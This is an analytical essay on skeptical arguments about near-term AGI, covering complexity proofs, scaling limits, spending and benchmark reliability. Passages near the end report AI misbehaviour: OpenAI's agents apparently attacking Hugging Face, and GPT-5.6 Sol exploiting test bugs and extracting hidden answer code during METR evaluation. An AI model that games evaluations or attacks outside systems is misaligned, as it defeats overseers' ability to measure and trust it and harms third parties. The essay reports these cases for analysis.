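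Suppose somebody has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She gives it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and it returns a program. She tests the program on new strings, repeats the procedure enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keeps the best program. If it does better than chance, a perfect program exists, because the promise excludes anything in between. If it doesn't, no perfect program exists. She has solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

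Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system that developers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however good it seems. They extend this conclusion to separate abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They argue that learning the abilities one at a time wouldn't help, because learning each one quickly and then assembling them quickly would be a fast method for the whole, which contradicts their conclusion.

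Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof is mistaken about where the examples come from. Van Rooij and colleagues state the problem for examples that record human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and most such distributions have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on Hirahara's strings without any contradiction. The proof shows only that no fast method learns everything, which computer scientists already knew.

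Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to other tasks. The proof does not depend on the behaviour being human, so it would also show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. Machines have done that since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness, which is a trivial task.

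Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A learning method exploits such structure through its inductive bias, its tendency to favour some patterns over others before it has seen any data. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to natural images. A problem from a hard class may itself be easy, and van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

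The proof might be repairable if some part of human behaviour were as hard to learn as the strings. For example, a person with pen and paper can follow a procedure that scrambles a message beyond recovery. A learner that saw only the messages and the results could not learn the procedure. But Guerzhoy points out that a learner which also saw the intermediate steps might do much better, and that programs already exist for most such complicated procedures. A repaired proof would have to concern behaviour that matters for its own sake, and it would have to let the learner see the helpful parts of the record.

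Children are another difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues, since every child learns to behave like a human from limited experience. They could rightly answer that evolution prepared the child's brain for the task, but a prepared brain is an inductive bias, which a machine could have too, and evolution had to find it first. Guerzhoy's 2026 paper argues that if no physical process can feasibly produce creatures that use language as people do, then either Earth was extraordinarily lucky or P = NP, which means that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but he finds it easier to believe than the luck. A less dramatic explanation is that producing such creatures was never intractable. Even so, a method can be tractable in theory and still cost more than any company could pay.

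Problems in practice have often been easier than the worst case. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) remarks that AI and other advances in computing have brought most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP, while secret codes remain unbreakable. Codes are hard to break because people designed them to be, whereas ordinary work was not designed to be hard to learn.

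The theorem is also about imitating people. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" as nearly the same, but the usual definitions of AGI require only human-level ability. A chess program that plays better than any human, for example, might be bad at predicting the moves people would make.

No success so far can refute the theorem, because it concerns how the resources required grow as situations become more complex. But van Rooij and colleagues also make claims about actual systems. They expect rigorous tests to show that no supposedly human-like system really is human-like, and they tell anyone who finds a system very human-like to test it more critically. A skeptic who follows this advice can explain away any evidence against her view.

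They were mainly attacking the claim that AGI is inevitable and close, and on this they have a point. They argue that we can know a search will succeed only if we have a method that provably finds the object in a realistic time, and nobody has one for AGI. Guerzhoy agrees that no proof of inevitability exists. But a forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance isn't claiming to have such a proof, so the lack of one gives her no reason to change her estimate.

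### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The oldest of the three arguments starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms and rules that a machine could follow and that is rich enough for arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that is true but unprovable by those rules. The philosopher John Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (1989 and 1994) argued that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that the statement is true. If so, they have an insight that the machine lacks, and no machine can match the human mind. The argument still has supporters, as Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) shows.

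The standard reply is that Gödel's proof only lets a mathematician conclude that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true without that condition, she has to know that the rules are consistent. If the rules describe her own reasoning in full, she can't be certain of that, because people make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves.

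In a related reply, Alan Turing argued that Gödel's theorem limits machines that never make mistakes, but that intelligence doesn't require infallibility, so a machine that made mistakes as people do might equal a human mathematician. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* objects that incompleteness still applies to machines that make random choices. This is true, but it counts against Turing only if people are free of the same limits, which nobody has shown.

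Penrose's argument doesn't rule out general intelligence in brains, because he thinks they do something that no ordinary computer can do. This commits him to a physical process in the brain that computers cannot imitate, and Gödel's theorem is evidence of one only if people have the insight he describes. Even if he is right, hardly any jobs require people to recognize Gödel statements. The theorem also hasn't kept machines from contributing to mathematics. Computational Complexity mentions recent proofs that AI created or helped to create. *Even more on AI and math* reports a solution to one of its author's open problems and raises the concern that mathematicians won't be able to understand all the proofs that machines produce.

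A narrower result does hold. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider an AI system that inspects computer programs. For each program, it answers "always stops", "doesn't always stop" or "don't know". They call the system accurate if its definite answers are never wrong, and trusted if its users assume that it is accurate.

They then construct a program, G, whose input is another program P and a record of the system at work. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always stops, G runs P on that same input and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise G stops at once. If the system is accurate, G always stops, because it runs only programs that stop. Anyone who trusts the system can follow this reasoning and be sure that G always stops.

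But an accurate system can never reach that verdict. If it did, someone could give G its own code together with the record of the verdict, and G would have to return an output different from its own output, which is impossible. So people who trust an accurate system can solve at least one problem that it can't. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for systems that give reliable probabilities instead of definite answers.

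Their definition of human-level reasoning is very strict, since it requires a system to match people on every problem for which a person can prove an answer. They acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out systems that meet looser definitions, and OpenAI's definition of AGI is far looser. An employer who wants a program checked would hardly care that the system answers "don't know" about G, but she would care that it might be wrong about other programs. The theorem doesn't establish how often that will happen.

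## Limits on compute, data, money and political consent

The case for near AGI relies on continued growth in inputs such as computing power, which many skeptics doubt can last much longer. Developers have improved their models largely by using far more computing power each year, and no industry can outgrow the world economy forever. Skeptics argue that progress will slow when the inputs do, and that AGI may take decades if it hasn't arrived by then. Because this argument is about when AGI will arrive, the existence of human brains doesn't count against it, as it does against arguments that AGI is impossible.

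### Diminishing returns

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, bases his version on scaling laws in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). OpenAI researchers published the best-known law in 2020. It has the form

L = aC^(−α),

where L is a model's prediction error, C is the compute that goes into training it, and a and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Strictly, the law can hold only for the reducible part of the error, because even a perfect model couldn't guess every next word. To halve L, developers must multiply C by 2^(1/α). The OpenAI researchers put α at about 0.05, so the multiplier is 2²⁰, or roughly a million. If compute grows fourfold a year, one halving takes ten years, and a second would take another ten and a trillion times the original compute. Data has a similar law, by which halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much text.

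But prediction error is a poor measure of ability. GPT-4 took about 5,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, which by this formula reduces the error by only 35%. Yet GPT-2 could barely write a coherent paragraph, while GPT-4 could solve difficult problems. Another 10,000-fold increase would cut the error by a similar amount, 37%. So the million-fold figure doesn't show that AGI is far away, though it does show that steady improvement has depended on exponential growth in resources. Ord concludes that progress has been impressive for the time it took but poor for the money spent.

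### How long spending can grow

After their first-quarter results in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital investment for that year, according to Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026). This was 77% more than in 2025. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives wage data that implies world output of at least $107 trillion a year. If the four firms' spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach about $70 trillion in 2034 and $124 trillion in 2035, passing world output after about nine years. If output is really 20% higher, that adds four months. If output also grows by 3.4% a year, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast for 2027 reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), that adds about another six months.

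Growth at this rate must end well before 2035, because four companies will not spend the whole world's income on data centers. This calculation doesn't show when growth will slow or whether the slowdown will be gentle. The companies' accounts are more useful for that. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by the end of October 2026 they planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion that year, and that their third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027, which would be a rise of about 37%, roughly half the growth rate of 2026. A Bank of America estimate in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* goes as high as $1.16 trillion, a rise of nearly 60%, although it may cover more than these four firms.

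The companies are also using up the cash they generate. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, by Fitzgerald's count. Together with the software company Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Further growth therefore depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds quickly. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day even though its cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The IMF counts a reassessment of AI's profitability among the main risks to the world economy.

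However, a sudden stop in spending seems unlikely. Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, and Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. A skeptic can use the companies' accounts to argue that spending will grow more slowly in the late 2020s, but not that the money has run out.

### Chips, power and data

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is the most detailed study of the physical limits. It examines whether the compute used for the largest training runs can keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). That is 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used, the increase cited in the case for near AGI. For each resource that could become a bottleneck, Epoch estimated how much developers could obtain by 2030 and how large a run that would allow.

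| Bottleneck | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million, counted as Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between steps that must run in order | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

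Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. This weakens the argument that physical limits will stop AI progress before then. But the study's low estimates for power, chips and data fall short of that target, and it doesn't settle whether anyone will pay for such a run.

Electricity needs show why growth in training compute would be hard to sustain long after 2030. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 27 megawatts, and the 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected better chips to cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by a factor of 2, and longer runs by a factor of 3. That leaves about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts, which is large but possible. Four more years of fourfold growth would multiply the compute by 256. If chips kept becoming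 more efficient at the 28% a year Epoch assumed, and developers found no other savings, a single run in 2034 would need about 570 gigawatts, more than the 477 gigawatts the whole United States generated on average in 2023.

So far, construction has kept up. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Another Epoch AI summary puts the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts. In 2025 Epoch projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, 2 million chips and $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Three doublings from New Carlisle's capacity would nearly reach 9 gigawatts and would take two and a half years at the recent pace.

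The skeptic has a stronger case on chips. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Supply is also uneven. Broadcom, which makes chips for Google, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Microsoft, however, cut its spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late with new capacity. Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a memory shortage could hold up everything else.

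If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, the leading laboratories must take an ever larger share of the chips. By Epoch's estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they have room to take more. But even taking all of it would be a one-time increase of only three- to fivefold in their share. They also need chips to serve customers, whose demand appears to be growing much faster than supply.

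Epoch estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow by only 50% by 2030. Images, video and sound might triple the usable total. Epoch also estimated that high-quality public text could run out between 2026 and 2032, which is compatible with the first estimate because most of the web is not high-quality text. Public text therefore can't supply another 2,000-fold increase. Whether this limit matters depends on how well synthetic data works where computers can't check the answers. Epoch could only speculate that synthetic data would add substantially to the supply.

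### Forecasts of a slowdown

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, turned these concerns into a forecast. In April 2025 he gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all work that people can do remotely, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. That threshold is narrower than most definitions of AGI because it excludes in-person work such as roofing and nursing. In an earlier discussion, *AI Timelines*, his median was 40 years, though for a slightly different threshold, the automation of 99% of remote jobs.

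Erdil extrapolates revenue, because no benchmark measures the ability to replace remote workers. He estimates that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year, and asks when sales of AI chips would reach that amount. Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, so sales would have to double between seven and eight times. Sales were doubling about once a year, and at that pace this would take seven or eight years. Erdil doubts that the pace will hold, because internet companies' revenue doubled every year during the 1990s but grew only a tenth as fast after the dot-com crash. He therefore assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings then take 26 years instead of seven.

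The whole gap between a short and a long timeline comes from that assumption. Erdil says the exact figure of 30% doesn't matter and that any slowdown would give multi-decade timelines, but a very mild slowdown would add only a few years. The evidence since April 2025 hasn't helped him much either. He noted that Nvidia's revenue had been growing by a fixed amount each quarter since early 2023, which would have meant a steadily falling growth rate. But the four big buyers have since raised their spending by 84% in a year. Eighteen months is a short test of a 20-year forecast, and spending may still slow in 2027.

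He also compares computers with brains. He expects that new systems will at first need at least as much compute as the people they replace. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, all human brains together perform about 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-center chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹, or about 1/2,500 as many. Erdil calculates that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year could buy ten times the compute of all human brains. But if installed compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would match all human brains in eight or nine years, by about 2033. So this argument, too, implies a late date for AGI only if growth slows. It also depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much compute a brain performs.

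Ord gives a reason to expect difficulty even if developers get enough chips. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and on letting models write much more text before they answer. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* reports his estimate that reinforcement learning is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less efficient than ordinary training. Ordinary training gives a model feedback on every word, while reinforcement learning may only give it feedback on whether the final answer was right, after pages of reasoning. Ord also estimates that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as tripling the compute it uses on each answer.

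Longer answers also make a model more expensive to use. Developers pay for training once, but someone pays for inference, the running of a finished model, every time it does a job. Ord told 80,000 Hours about a puzzle that his ten-year-old child could solve and that a hired person would do for less than $5, yet a preview of OpenAI's model o3 needed a vast amount of computing to solve it. A system that could do every job but cost far more than a person wouldn't be AGI by Open Philanthropy's definition, which requires roughly human cost.

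In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+", a forecast that, unlike most skeptical ones, can be tested soon. He thinks developers can still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it uses as much compute as ordinary training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He also warns that benchmarks may not show the slowdown, because they often ignore cost and focus on the kinds of task that developers train on.

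A participant in the same discussion objected that the value of AI may grow as fast as its cost. Someone who pays by the hour would value a two-hour task at twice as much as a one-hour task, so a model that costs four times as much for the longer task looks like a bad deal. But a model that can run a whole project may be worth far more than the hours it saves. Ord allows for this in his Forethought essay, saying that replacing more than half of human labor could justify enormous bills. The limit on spending is then how long investors will wait for returns.

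### Cheaper routes to the same ability

The main reply to all of these forecasts is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. Ord uses an Epoch estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. If hardware also grows fourfold each year, "effective compute" grows twelvefold. Other estimates of algorithmic progress go as high as sixtyfold a year. The difference is crucial to the skeptic because, even if the world stopped adding chips, better algorithms alone would multiply effective compute by a million in under 13 years at the low estimate and in about three and a half at the high one.

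Ord answers, correctly, that better algorithms reduce the constant a but don't change the exponent α, so the next halving of the error still takes a million times more effective compute. But a developer whose algorithms triple effective compute every year keeps reducing the error without buying more hardware. Erdil argues more persuasively that many important improvements work only at large scale and take large experiments to discover. If so, algorithmic progress will slow when growth in compute does, and the same shortage would hold back automated researchers. A high estimate of algorithmic progress may also reflect how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing ability with less compute, which is easier than reaching a new one.

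Prices have fallen even faster than Ord's threefold figure. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost between about $1 and $111 a year from now. This largely answers the complaint about o3's expensive puzzle, provided that a system that can do the job already exists. It is a weaker answer to the claim that each new ability costs more to reach than the last. Erdil observes that agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, have been more expensive than earlier programs and have improved less on human speed.

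Future methods also need not follow present scaling laws. Children learn to speak from far less language than today's models are trained on, which shows that much more efficient ways of learning exist. Ord's essay for Forethought raises the possibility that someone will find one after the industry has built its enormous data centers, and that AI abilities will then jump. If spending slowed, those data centers would remain, though companies would build fewer new ones.

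### A higher chance now and a lower one later

If inputs are growing unusually fast and must soon slow down, AGI is more likely to arrive in the next few years than in a typical later period of the same length. This is because developers are trying new scales of computing faster than they will be able to later, and if one of those scales is enough for AGI, they will find out soon.

A simple model shows how a slowdown in compute growth could delay AGI. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings a 5% chance of AGI, if AGI hasn't already arrived. Suppose also that effective compute grows twelvefold a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, then doubles each year. The chance of AGI is then a little over 5% in each of the four fast years and about 1.5% in each later year. The cumulative chance is 20% by the end of 2030 but doesn't reach 50% until about 2061. Without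 the slowdown, it would reach 50% in 2039.

The 5% is invented, and real abilities may come in jumps or need ideas that no amount of computing supplies. But in the model, the slowdown adds 22 years to the median without changing the chance of AGI by 2030, so a skeptic whose median is 2061 still has to take that chance seriously. To argue that AGI won't come this decade, a skeptic needs a different argument, for example that present methods lack some necessary ability.

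### War, regulation and deliberate slowing

Politics could stop the growth earlier than economics would. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation, a change in investors' mood and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons current trends might break. A war over Taiwan would be the most drastic disruption, because factories there make most of the world's advanced chips. If computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of it is less than a year old, so a halt in deliveries would have an effect almost at once. But existing machines would keep running. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, and researchers could use the machines they already had to keep improving algorithms while other countries built factories.

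OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately slowed some of their training in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had paused riskier parts of its training for several weeks. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate the speed of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI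 Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

These events show that developers will slow down when their systems frighten them, but they hardly affect a forecast measured in decades. A two-week pause is about 0.2% of 20 years. To move AGI from 2035 to 2045, governments and companies would have to cut the average speed of progress by more than half for 18 years. Data center construction can also continue while training is paused, so a laboratory may resume with more chips than it had before. The four big companies' spending plans for 2026 barely changed between July and October, and Fitzgerald attributes the only cut to late deliveries. The pauses are also awkward evidence for a skeptic, since the companies stopped because their systems had become more capable than they could safely control.

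Longer delays would need the consent of governments, and President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." That policy could change after a disaster, and an American slowdown would matter more than people usually suggest when they talk about a race with China. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Huawei's site grew 2.5-fold a year and Colossus 2 did not grow, catching up would take nearly three years. But a slowdown would eventually have to include China to delay AGI by decades.

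A skeptic who relies on politics therefore has to estimate both how likely an interruption is and how long it would last. Suppose she would otherwise put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 50%, but sees a 10% chance of a war or treaty severe enough to rule it out by then. Her estimate falls only to 45%. To bring it down to 25%, she would have to put the chance of such an interruption at 50%.

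## Whether test results overstate progress

Even if developers keep getting more chips, data and money, a skeptic can doubt how much ability these have bought. The usual evidence is benchmark scores. A model scores higher than its predecessor, so it is presumably better at the kind of task in the test. Scores rise in many fields at once, so its abilities are presumably becoming general, and if the trend continues it will soon match people at most work. This inference can break in four places:

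- The training data may contain the answers, so that the model recalls what it seems to work out.
- The test may be faulty, and reject right answers or accept wrong ones.
- Developers may optimize for the test, which raises the score more than the ability behind it.
- The tasks may be so unlike real work that skill at them doesn't carry over.

Leaked answers are hard to rule out because developers train models on much of the public web. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect leaks. They also cite an experiment in which researchers hid an incorrect option in multiple-choice questions and commercial models could guess the missing text, which is difficult to explain unless the models had seen the questions before.

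Developers can optimize for a test without cheating. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and luck typically shifts a score by 10 points, the best of the ten will on average score about 15 points too high. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that developers increasingly train on the benchmarks themselves or on close imitations. They point to medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing, but became unstable after minor changes to the data.

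### SWE-bench Verified

Leaked answers can raise a score and faulty tests can lower it, and both happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Each problem comes from an issue reported in an open-source Python project. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It can't see the tests, and it passes if its change satisfies the ones the old code failed and doesn't break anything that worked. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and threw out the bad ones.

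The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out why, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one specific implementation. For example, one test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name not given in the problem, so correct solutions without it failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the problem didn't specify.

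OpenAI audited only the problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% found faulty amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. These flaws made the models look worse than they were. If no honest solution could pass the faulty problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the record of 80.9% was already close to that ceiling.

Leaked test problems and solutions made AI models look better. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem from a snippet of the problem's description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem and its solution when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the problem description didn't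 mention, and in its written reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled that parameter from the project's release history.

Suppose a model solved 400 of the 500 problems, including 31 unsound ones that it solved from memory. It would still have solved 369 of the 418 sound problems, or 88%. Memory may have helped with the sound problems too, and nobody knows how often. So the audit is good evidence that a gain of a few points near the top of the scale meant little, but not that the models can't program. OpenAI has stopped reporting the score.

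OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models scored about 23% at its release. Landgrebe and Smith note that comparable models scored above 70% on the old test, but acknowledge that the new problems are longer and harder. The best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI, which has since audited that benchmark too. An earlier OpenAI check found that leaks were much rarer than in the old test and that no model could reproduce a complete solution. Some of the rise may come from optimizing for the test, but skeptics can no longer rely on the 23% score as evidence.

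Passing the tests is also a lower standard than doing the job. METR (2026) reported that real projects would not accept many of the changes that pass SWE-bench. Code that works but that programmers have to rewrite still saves them some time, though less than the score suggests.

### How METR measures time horizons

Scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable, and a benchmark stops being informative once models reach the top. METR's time horizon gets around both problems by using human working time as a common scale. The steps below follow Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*:

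1. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task. The original tasks ranged from small steps that take a few seconds to research problems that can occupy an expert for eight hours.
2. It runs each model about eight times on every task and counts the successes.
3. For each model, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time and h and β are constants that best fit the model's results.
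4. It reads off the task length at which the chance is 50%, which is h.

A 50% horizon of 12 hours applies only to tasks like METR's. It doesn't mean that a model works for 12 hours, or that it can do half of everything a person can do in that time.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the more useful figure for deciding how much work to delegate without review. On the curve above, it equals h divided by 4^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four, which fits β = 1. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less.

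Most of the figures below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from METR's revised test of November 2026, as reported by The Information and cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), so it isn't strictly comparable with the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
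| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The seven-month doubling time cited in the case for near AGI comes from METR's first report, in 2025. Before the November update, METR's results file gave a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, according to a chart kept by the writer Dror Poleg. By Faisal's account, the update puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year.

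### How far to trust the numbers

Recent horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR researcher David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it can do, but only five of the 228 tasks in the suite it used until November were designed to take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20%, which is only about five weeks of progress at the latest pace.

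Cheating made a much bigger difference when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, and doing so gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

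The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of four and a half doublings, or 16 months of progress at the latest pace. Counting the attempts as failures ignores the chance that the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly, counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do, and leaving them out removes several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

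Critics have also questioned the human times. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. This is a reasonable objection to the horizons, but it weakens the trend less. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried several such corrections. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

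METR may have used stronger people for the harder tasks, though this hasn't been tested. If so, they would have finished sooner than average workers, and METR would have underestimated how long those tasks take. Correcting for that would probably make progress look faster, which doesn't help the skeptic.

Gregory Lewis makes a more basic criticism in *General capability* (2026), which is that no measure of AI ability has equal units. One more degree on a thermometer is always the same amount of extra heat, but going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may be a much smaller achievement than going from one-week to two-week tasks, or a bigger one. "Exponential progress" therefore describes growth in task length, and how quickly ability itself is growing depends on the scale chosen. Lewis is right, but this is equally a problem for skeptics who say that progress has stalled. Task length also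 matters even if it doesn't measure intelligence, because employers pay for hours of work.

### Tests and real work

The most serious criticism is that the tasks are unlike real work. METR listed the main differences itself, and Witkin quotes them. A computer can score every task, none involves other agents, and few punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. METR's original announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), acknowledged that models couldn't reliably do even the work of a remote assistant, and that it was unclear how the results corresponded to "real-world impact". Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that readers still took the study as confirmation of AGI within five years.

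METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has since added much longer tasks to the test and some that call for judgment. In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check, but the models did badly on tasks that required deciding what was worth doing.

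In the same month, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the benchmark with work inside AI companies. After adjusting for impossible tasks and broken tools, it put the 80% horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times programmers with general skills, while someone who already knows the code may work up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

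OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours allows a rough fit of METR's curve. On this fit, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 12.6 to 16.4 minutes, a rate at which it would double every 19 months.

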